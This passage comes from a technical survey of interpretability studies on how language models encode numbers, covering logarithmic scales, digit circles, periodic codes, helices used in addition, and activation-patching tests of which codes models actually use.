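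A control with random strings of letters raises another doubt, because length alone was enough to produce almost the same compression. The strings were as long as the numbers, and in Pythia their main axis closely followed the order of their lengths, with an index of 0.53 compared with 0.54 for numbers. The researchers point out that the main axis explained more of the variance for numbers (31%) than for letters (16%), which suggests that the numbers have additional structure.

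The exponent of 0.01 in the Weber's law study may be only the lowest value the study searched, and the negative exponents in the table add to this doubt.

### Digits on circles

The circular probes of Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, read digits instead of magnitude. For each position in a number, such as the tens, they fitted two linear outputs to

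(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

where d is the digit. These are the coordinates of ten evenly spaced points on a circle. The angle of the two outputs then gives the predicted digit.

Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. With the numbers written in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, although base 5 did better. The Llama result is more surprising because its tokenizer gives each number up to 999 a single token, without separating the digits.

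An ordinary linear probe for the digit's value would do poorly on such a circle, where 9 and 0 are neighbours. If all ten digits were equally common, it could explain at most 63% of the variance in that value. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that digits have a similar circular layout in deeper layers and that linear probes recovered the results of three-digit arithmetic poorly.

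Levy and Geva also tried to read the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions, which worked for fewer than 1% of the numbers. They took this as evidence that the models represent digits rather than values. But neighbouring positions are 36 degrees apart on the digit circle and only 0.18 degrees on the large one, so the second test requires 200 times the precision. A magnitude axis would fail it too, because with the 2.3% error that Yuchi and colleagues achieved, a predicted value is typically off by more than half a unit once the number exceeds about 22. The failure is evidence against an exact representation of value along one circle, but not against an approximate one along a line. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the models may hold several redundant representations at once.

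Digit circles would produce a distinctive RDM. If each circle has radius R, two digits k steps apart have a squared distance of 4R² sin²(πk/10), and these squared distances add up across digit positions. The table compares four pairs.

| Pair | Squared distance on digit circles | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 0.38 R² | 1 |
| 199 and 200 | 1.15 R² | 3 |
| 100 and 900 | 1.38 R² | 1 |
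| 100 and 600 | 4 R² | 1 |

On digit circles, 900 is closer to 100 than 600 is, which would not be true on any scale of magnitude. Edit distance, the other measure of written form, is the same between any two of these numbers, because they differ only in the first digit. If the circles represent missing leading digits as zeros, then the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1000 are all equally far apart, as in the padded digit code, so digit circles alone cannot produce a logarithmic RDM.

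The mixture of spelling and magnitude that Marjieh and colleagues found in models' similarity ratings also appears in their activations. The researchers trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the similarity question, one to predict the edit distance between the two numbers and the other to predict their ratio-based distance. They used 9,500 pairs for training and 250,000 for evaluation. The ratio probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the ratio-based distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe was less specific; its predictions correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with the ratio-based distance. Both probes read a relation between two numbers that the model has already compared, so they do not show how it encodes either number.

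Llama 3 8B's mistakes also suggest that it uses individual digits. When Levy and Geva asked it to compare two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 94% of the time for the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it compared noisy magnitudes, differences in the hundreds should have been by far the easiest.

### Periodic codes shared across models

A sinusoidal code also uses circles, but the position on each circle depends on the whole number rather than on one digit. The two codes agree for the units, where both have a period of 10, but differ for the tens. On a tens-digit circle, 19 and 20 are 36 degrees apart because the digit changes from 1 to 2, while on a circle with period 100 they are 3.6 degrees apart.

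*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe built from sine waves that identifies numbers almost perfectly from their input embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. One model, OLMo 2 32B, did not follow the pattern. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the approach to every layer and to ordinary sentences. Their probe gives each candidate number n a score, the sum over j of

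aⱼ sin(fⱼn + φⱼ) · (Wx)ⱼ

and picks the number with the highest score. Training sets the amplitudes a, the frequencies f, the phases φ and the matrix W. On numbers absent from the training data, accuracy was usually above 90%, with the exceptions mostly in the first and last layers.

This accuracy does not exclude a magnitude axis. Any function of the numbers from 0 to 999, including the logarithm, is a sum of sine waves, and a wave with a period of 2,000 can rise steadily over the whole range. The finding is informative because a few frequencies are unusually strong. A scalar logarithm would have a spectrum that falls smoothly from low frequencies to high ones, without peaks at periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

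Štefánik and colleagues also used RSA to compare number embeddings across eight models. Similarity between models was higher for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models, although the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest set that matched completely. These results show that the models share a geometry, and the frequency analysis reveals more about its form than the RSA scores do.

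Frequency analysis nevertheless has the same blind spot as an RDM. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, calculate the power at a frequency ν by applying a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the N numbers from 0 to N − 1. Writing the inner products in terms of squared distances turns their formula into

power(ν) = −(1/2N) Σ d(m, n)² cos(2πν(m − n))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of numbers and ν is a nonzero multiple of 1/N. The other terms cancel because a cosine sums to zero over complete cycles. An exact Euclidean RDM therefore fixes the whole power spectrum. The spectrum in fact contains less information, because it depends only on the average squared distance between numbers that are 1 apart, 2 apart and so on.

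A peak at period 10 does not prove that there is a circle. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every type of language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. That list has one value per number and contains no circle. Its peaks reflect regular patterns in how often people use each number.

The researchers proved that a peak at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the remainder of n after division by T, because the embeddings of numbers with the same remainder may be so spread out that the groups overlap. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a trained transformer. The probe performed at chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM was trained on the same text and had more power at period 10 than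 the transformer.

To find out why models converge on these codes, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency the same. The peaks remained, but probe accuracy fell to chance. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, whereas readable remainders require the links between numbers and the words and other numbers around them. Because frequency alone can shape number embeddings, it could also be a partial cause of logarithmic distances.

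### Years and distance from the present

To find the source of the models' compressed judgments of time, Li and colleagues selected units in the feedforward layers that responded much more strongly to a number labelled "Year" than to the same number labelled "Number". In the largest models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective units was lowest near 2025 and rose for years further into the past or future. The researchers fitted log |2025 − year| to the activity in each layer and concluded that the units use a logarithmic code. In Qwen2.5-72B, the best layer gave an R² of 0.756 for past years.

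An R² of 0.756 is not enough to show that the activity follows a logarithmic scale. If the activity had grown exactly in proportion to the number of years before 2025, a logarithmic fit to the years 1525 to 2024 would have had an R² of 0.77. Li and colleagues did not fit a linear or power scale for comparison.

Average activity alone could not account for the similarity judgments either. If it rose equally on both sides of 2025, it would be the same for 1925 and 2125, so the distance between them based on average activity would be zero. The measure that best matched most models' judgments places these years far apart, because it adds two years' logarithmic distances from 2025 when the years lie on opposite sides of it. Something else in the activations must separate the past from the future.

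The scale that fits also depends on the layer. In the Qwen models, linear probes recovered the logarithmic distance between two year numbers in early layers, but in the final layers they recovered the distance measured from 2025 much better than the logarithmic distance.

### Orders of magnitude in web text

Bassi and Tomar's result looks the hardest to reconcile with logarithmic distances. They grouped numbers from web text by digit count, from one to nine digits, and averaged the activations in each group. The first principal component of the nine averages explained only 40–62% of their variance, and reaching 90% took four or five components.

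But a logarithmic scale can have more than one dimension. The table shows the results that three codes would give for nine groups spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The thermometer code has one threshold between each pair of neighbouring groups, and the place code has tuning curves with a standard deviation of one decade.

| Code | Share of the first component | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|
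| Scalar logarithm | 100% | 1 |
| Thermometer code | 62% | 4 |
| Place code | 43% | 4 |
| Measured in the three models | 40–62% | 4–5 |

For the thermometer code, the variance of component k is proportional to 1/sin²(10k°), so it declines slowly after the first component. Both the thermometer code and the place code still rank the distances as the logarithmic model does. Either code would produce the dimensions that Bassi and Tomar measured, which are evidence only against the scalar logarithm. A separate table in their study suggests that the first component's share of the variance reached 95% in at least one layer of Qwen3-4B, so the result may not hold throughout that model.

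The sparse autoencoder features of the two Gemma models support the same conclusion. Bassi and Tomar took the 20 features whose average activity differed most between the nine groups. None of them rose or fell steadily with magnitude, though up to 12 responded mainly to a few of the groups, as units in a place code do. A smooth pattern of distances doesn't require individual features to behave in any particular way, because RDMs don't depend on the choice of basis.

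The features did not form a tidy place code, though. Their responses were erratic, and the nine averages showed no clear order along the main components. Evenly spaced thermometer and place codes would both show such an order. Large numbers are rare in web text, so some of the averages are probably based on few examples. Numbers of different sizes also tend to appear in different contexts, such as dates, prices and populations, so the averages would also reflect differences in context.

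### Which findings fit together

One layer can contain both a logarithmic axis and digit circles. If they lie in perpendicular directions, the circles add the same amount, c², to every squared distance between 1, 10, 100 and 1000. If one decade is the unit of length along the axis, the distance between two of these numbers k decades apart is √(c² + k²). The Spearman correlation between these distances and the logarithmic model is exactly 1, and the Pearson correlation never falls below 0.987, however large the circles are. Such a layer could therefore produce a near-perfect logarithmic match, an accurate probe for log *n* and accurate probes for the digits.

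For larger sets of numbers, magnitude and periodicity affect different parts of the RDM. On a circle of radius R with a period of 2, 5 or 10, the average squared distance between any two separate blocks of ten, such as 20–29 and 700–709, is 2R², so these circles have no effect on the coarse arrangement. A logarithmic axis has almost no effect on the distances between close neighbours, since 500 and 501 are less than a thousandth of a decade apart. An RDM therefore mostly reflects magnitude when the numbers are widely spaced, and digits and periods when they are consecutive. This may partly explain why the logarithmic model fitted Llama so much better over the range from 1 to 1000 than between 70 and 130.

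The evidence conflicts with a scalar logarithm as the complete code. Digits can be read separately, the main axis explains only 31–60% of the variance, and numbers spanning nine orders of magnitude spread over four or five dimensions. A single straight line could not produce any of these findings, but a logarithmic direction within a larger code is compatible with all three.

Results also differ on how orderly the magnitudes are. AlQuabeh and colleagues found numbers in almost perfect order along the main axis of five models, while Bassi and Tomar found no clear order in theirs. The two studies used different models and also different text, with a fixed prompt in the first and web pages in the second. Yuchi and colleagues saw a similar contrast within a single model, where magnitudes were much harder to read from scientific papers than from templates. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes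 trained on arithmetic templates transferred poorly to natural sentences, whereas probes trained on natural sentences worked on both. The five short carrier sentences in the Weber's law study are closer to templates, so its logarithmic pattern may be cleaner than the one in ordinary text.

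## What changes when a number's representation is altered

When one layer carries several codes, neither distances nor probes show which of them the model uses to produce its answer. To find out, researchers alter the activations and measure how the output changes, a method called activation patching. They may add a vector to a representation, replace it with one from another prompt, or remove some of its directions.

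### What each format predicts

Suppose later layers use a scalar logarithm, x(*n*) = a + log(*n*) · u. Adding s · u to the representation of *n* gives a + (log *n* + s) · u, which multiplies every number by the same factor. The vector that turns 10 into 20 also turns 60 into 120, and the midpoint between the representations of 10 and 1000 represents 100. On a linear scale, the vector that turns 10 into 20 would turn 60 into 70, and the midpoint would represent 505.

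The other formats do not place numbers along a straight line, so the same operations usually produce a state that belongs to no number.

| Code | Halfway between 10 and 1000 | 60 plus the change from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar logarithm | 100 | 120 |
| Linear scale | 505 | 70 |
| Place code, narrow tuning | Weak activity around both 10 and 1000 | 60, with extra activity around 20 |
| Digit code | A blend of the digits of 10 and 1000 | A tens digit that is both 6 and 2 |
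| Helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 505 on the line, but a multiple of 10 on the circles | 70 on the line, but about 53 on the largest circle |

An experimenter would have to turn the largest circle of the helix by 36 degrees to add 10, which requires adding a different vector for each starting number. In the digit code, the halfway state does not represent the 1 in the hundreds place of 100.

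A place code with broad tuning can look like the scalar logarithm. For the bell-shaped curves of the earlier examples, the state halfway between the representations of 10 and 1000 is closest to the representation of 100 if the tuning has a standard deviation above about 0.71 decades. Below that, it is closest to the representations of 10 and 1000. Units with bell-shaped tuning occur in language models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) shows one unit in Llama-3.1-8B that responds most to numbers near 18, and another whose response changes steadily with the number.

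These predictions assume that later layers use the whole representation. If they read only a logarithmic direction, even a curved code passes both tests. For example, the units of a logarithmic thermometer code sum to the logarithm. Averaging the codes for 10 and 1000 gives the same sum as the code for 100, even though the average has half-active units and matches no number's code. Passing the tests would therefore show that the model reads a logarithm along a straight direction, but the representation could still contain other structure.

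### Shifts along a logarithmic direction

Cacioli tested whether a logarithmic direction affects comparisons. The direction came from the ridge probe that predicts log *n* from the 26 average representations in the Weber's law study. For each of 200 comparison prompts, Cacioli moved the activations along this direction by four amounts and recorded the change in the probability of the model's answer. Ten random directions served as the control.

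The registered version of the experiment used numbers written in digits and failed in both models. Llama and Mistral answered 97.6% and 99.4% of these questions correctly, which left the shifts little room to change anything. Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with the harder mixed-format questions.

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
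| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.011 or 0.001 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 |

The distances matched the logarithmic model best at layer 23 in Llama and layer 22 in Mistral. For Llama's layer 23, the paper's table gives a change of 0.001, but its text gives 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. Only the figures in the text produce the ratio of 1.22 between the two changes. If those figures are right, the effect fell from 2.8 percentage points at layer 5 to 1.1 at layer 23, rather than to the 0.1 implied by the table.

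Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest logarithmic distances are not the ones the model uses for comparison. Llama's ratios support this, but Mistral's fell only from 2.85 to 2.29. Even the largest effect, 2.8 points, is small.

Random directions are also a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, with a typical cosine of 1/64, so moving along it should do little. The ratio at layer 5 shows that the fitted direction matters more than an arbitrary one, but that direction could carry something that rises with magnitude, such as the number of digits, rather than magnitude itself. With only ten controls, a direction no different from the others would come first one time in 11.

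The experiment doesn't test the logarithmic format either, because a direction fitted to log *n* will also follow other increasing functions of *n*. To test that, Cacioli would have had to check whether a shift that effectively turns 20 into 30 also turns 200 into 300.

The weak effect at layer 23 also does not rule out the use of magnitude there. The probe's perfect fit does not determine its direction, because adding any vector perpendicular to the differences between the 26 representations keeps the fit perfect. The direction can therefore vary in 4,071 dimensions, and Cacioli tried one direction. If ten separate directions carried the logarithm and the next layer averaged them, a shift along one would have a tenth of the full effect. If the next layer used an angle on a circle, a straight shift might mainly move the state off the circle. Cacioli acknowledges that the use of magnitude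 could be nonlinear or spread over several subspaces.

Timing may explain the result better than format does. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B computes a sum, it copies one of the inputs to the last token of the prompt around layer 15 and combines the inputs at layer 18. If the closely related Llama-3-8B compares numbers on a similar schedule, a shift at the number's own position in layer 23 comes too late to affect the answer, whatever the format.

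Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) doesn't require choosing a direction in advance. It trains a subspace so that swapping its coordinates between two prompts changes the answer in the way a hypothesis predicts. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) applies DAS to questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, in seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. If a model converted each quantity to a logarithm on one shared scale, swapping subspaces for those two logarithms should control its answer best. But swapping worked better with one subspace for the difference between the logarithms of the numerals and another for the difference between the logarithms of the units. The shared-scale subspaces still did better than chance.

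Even these logarithmic differences may not act as continuous quantities. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer when two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Which numeral was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76% of the variance, compared with 6% for the exact logarithmic differences. The researchers add that their tests do not identify a unique mechanism.

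### Straight and curved paths between numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the midpoint test. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 100, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right average and spread. The model's states for averages from 300 to 700 formed a curve. When the researchers moved the last-layer state for 300 in a straight line towards the state for 700, the predictions around 500 had too wide a spread. Moving it along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

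A straight-line code would not produce this difference, because the two paths would be the same. However, the experiment altered the model's estimate of an average, not its representation of a number it had read. The range is also too narrow to reveal much about the scale, since the midpoint of 300 and 700 is 458 on a logarithmic scale and 500 on a linear one.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for ages in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts were problems such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" At layer 28, they averaged the states for each answer, fitted a curve through the averages, and moved the state from one age to another in 50 steps. The answer passed through the ages in order when the state followed the curve, but jumped between ages that were not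 neighbours when it followed a straight line.

The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention, which came to a total of 13.49 for straight paths and 5.21 for curved ones. This comparison somewhat favours the curve because the curve passes through the averages of real states for the intermediate ages. The researchers therefore worked backwards from natural outputs, searching for states that would produce them without requiring those states to lie on the curve. These states followed the curve better than a straight line did, but only moderately well for ages (R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24).

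Distances along the curve correlated with differences in the model's output at 0.999, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. An ordinary Euclidean RDM of this layer would therefore be a poor guide to how the model's answers change.

In such experiments, a patched state may be unlike anything the model produces on its own, so the model's response may reveal little about normal processing. But if ages lay along a line, every point on a straight path between two of them would be a state the model normally produces. The middle of the path is unlike those states, which is evidence against a straight-line code, even if the model's exact response there means little.

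### Helices in addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, replaced representations with an idealised version. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and fitted the representation of the first number, *a*, with a helix. The helix had one direction proportional to *a*, not its logarithm, and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

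To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's representation with the helix's version of *a*, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the original sum. For comparison, they also inserted the real representation of *a*, its first nine principal components, the circles without the straight direction, and a degree-nine polynomial in *a*. The table gives the rise for each at its best layer.

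| Task | Real representation | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

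On addition problems, the helix recovered 86% of the real representation's effect, the circles alone 82%, and the polynomial 37%. The polynomial, of degree nine, can follow log *a* closely over most of this range, so a scalar logarithm would probably have done no better. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so having many adjustable functions does not alone explain the helix's success. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole representation.

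Circles suit addition because angles add. On a circle with period 10, turning by the angle for *a* and then by the angle for *b* gives the last digit of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, where feedforward layers combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*. To test this, they replaced the state at the last token with a fitted helix for *a* + *b*. In some layers of GPT-J, this nine-function fit worked better than 27 principal components.

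Smooth information about size seems to matter more for division and multiplication, where the polynomial recovered 83% of the effect when the model divided by 5 and 62% when it multiplied by 1.5. The helix did worse than nine principal components on both tasks and on the equation, which suggests that the model uses something the helix lacks. A logarithm would be useful for multiplying by 1.5, which is a fixed shift on a logarithmic scale, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not include a logarithmic fit.

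The numbers stopped at 99, which avoids a break in the representation. In GPT-J, the first principal component is roughly linear up to 99 and jumps at 100. Cacioli's distances in other models also show a step at 100.

The importance of periodic directions also varies between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace that controls the answers to sums in Gemma4-12B. They altered only the 11 directions within it most closely aligned with sine waves. These directions recovered 23% of the subspace's effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

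### Ordinary addition behind the months

Feucht and colleagues show that a model can have a clear geometric pattern but compute with a different one. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, with December next to January. To answer "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than turning the circle by half a revolution.

The researchers used DAS to find subspaces for the results of ordinary sums and of month questions, then moved the contents of these subspaces between prompts. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the state from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. Across month questions, the expected number appeared in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100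 too large. Even when the model had given the wrong month, the inserted state often contained the right sum.

A small group of units performs most of this computation. Setting 28 units in the feedforward block of layer 18 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other units in the block reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups that respond with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the model uses the same units for months, weekdays and hours.

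Feucht and colleagues also changed the positions on these circles, using probes trained only on ordinary sums. The model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours changed to the intended ones, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size. This shows that the circles can control the answer, but removing the 28 units is better evidence that the model normally relies on the circles.

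The circle of months does appear at the last token, but only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. An RDM from those layers, or from the word "August" itself, would suggest a code with period 12, which the addition at layer 18 does not use. Llama's logarithmic distances at layer 23 could likewise reflect something other than the comparison.

### Character counts on a curve

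Quantities that a model computes itself can also have curved codes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line.

The average states for counts from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in this count. Capturing 95% of the variance in those states took six dimensions. Ten learned features covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts, like the units of a place code. The ranges widened as the count grew, as they would in a place code on either a logarithmic or a square-root scale.

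To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's subspace from an early layer and, as a control, removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the curve's subspace made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and changed them little elsewhere. They also took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average state for 42 with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

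Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension would not be enough, partly because of resolution. If neighbouring counts must be a distance δ apart to be distinguishable, 150 counts on a line span 149δ, so some vectors have to be very long. A curve can keep the counts apart with vectors of similar length.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line's width. Attention heads compare two vectors by their inner product. If each quantity were a single positive value, the inner product would be the product of the two values, which keeps growing as either value increases and has no peak where they match. If the quantities are points on a circle, the inner product depends on the difference between their angles and is largest when the angles are equal. The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width,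 and this alignment signals that the end of the line is near. The argument also applies to a scalar logarithm, since the product of two logarithms has no peak where the values match.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar code in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 5, the average states for counts from 1 to 150 formed a helix, and three dimensions accounted for 96.8% of their variance. Removing these dimensions sharply increased the error in line-break position, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

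They then trained a small set of added weights to bring the states closer to an ideal helix with evenly spaced counts. The training never used the model's predictions, yet the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

Another test complicates the seemingly strong evidence that a cleaner helix improves the count. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. Ordinary training also gave a lower error than training on the geometry, even though its helix was less regular. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the relevant dimensions in the original model, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after training on the geometry.

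The same thing happened with the month questions. Training the periodic directions raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying those directions into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on the geometry must therefore have changed other parts of the representation that later layers use. The removal experiment shows that the model needs the helix's dimensions, but the exact shape of the helix seems to matter much less.

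### Matching geometry in different directions

Patching can also test whether two tasks use the same directions, which RSA cannot do. Juan and colleagues gave Gemma4-12B addition and subtraction problems as text or images, and used DAS to learn a separate 22-dimensional subspace for each of the four combinations. When they used the text subspace on images with the same operation, or the image subspace on text, they recovered an average of 53.2% of the effect. Rotating the changes and rescaling them by a single factor raised this to 91.4%, whereas a random rotation failed. The model therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same way for text and images but in different directions.

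The subspaces also contain information that the model seems not to use until it writes its next token. Gemma writes a number one digit at a time. Nine of the 22 dimensions separate the ten digits in the output layer, which cannot read the other 13. Juan and colleagues could still identify the number from these 13 dimensions 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, but changing them barely affected the digit the model was writing. They then swapped the 13 dimensions between pairs of numbers with the same first digit, before the model wrote that digit. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to that of the other number. Measuring only the first digit would have wrongly suggested that the model did not use this information.
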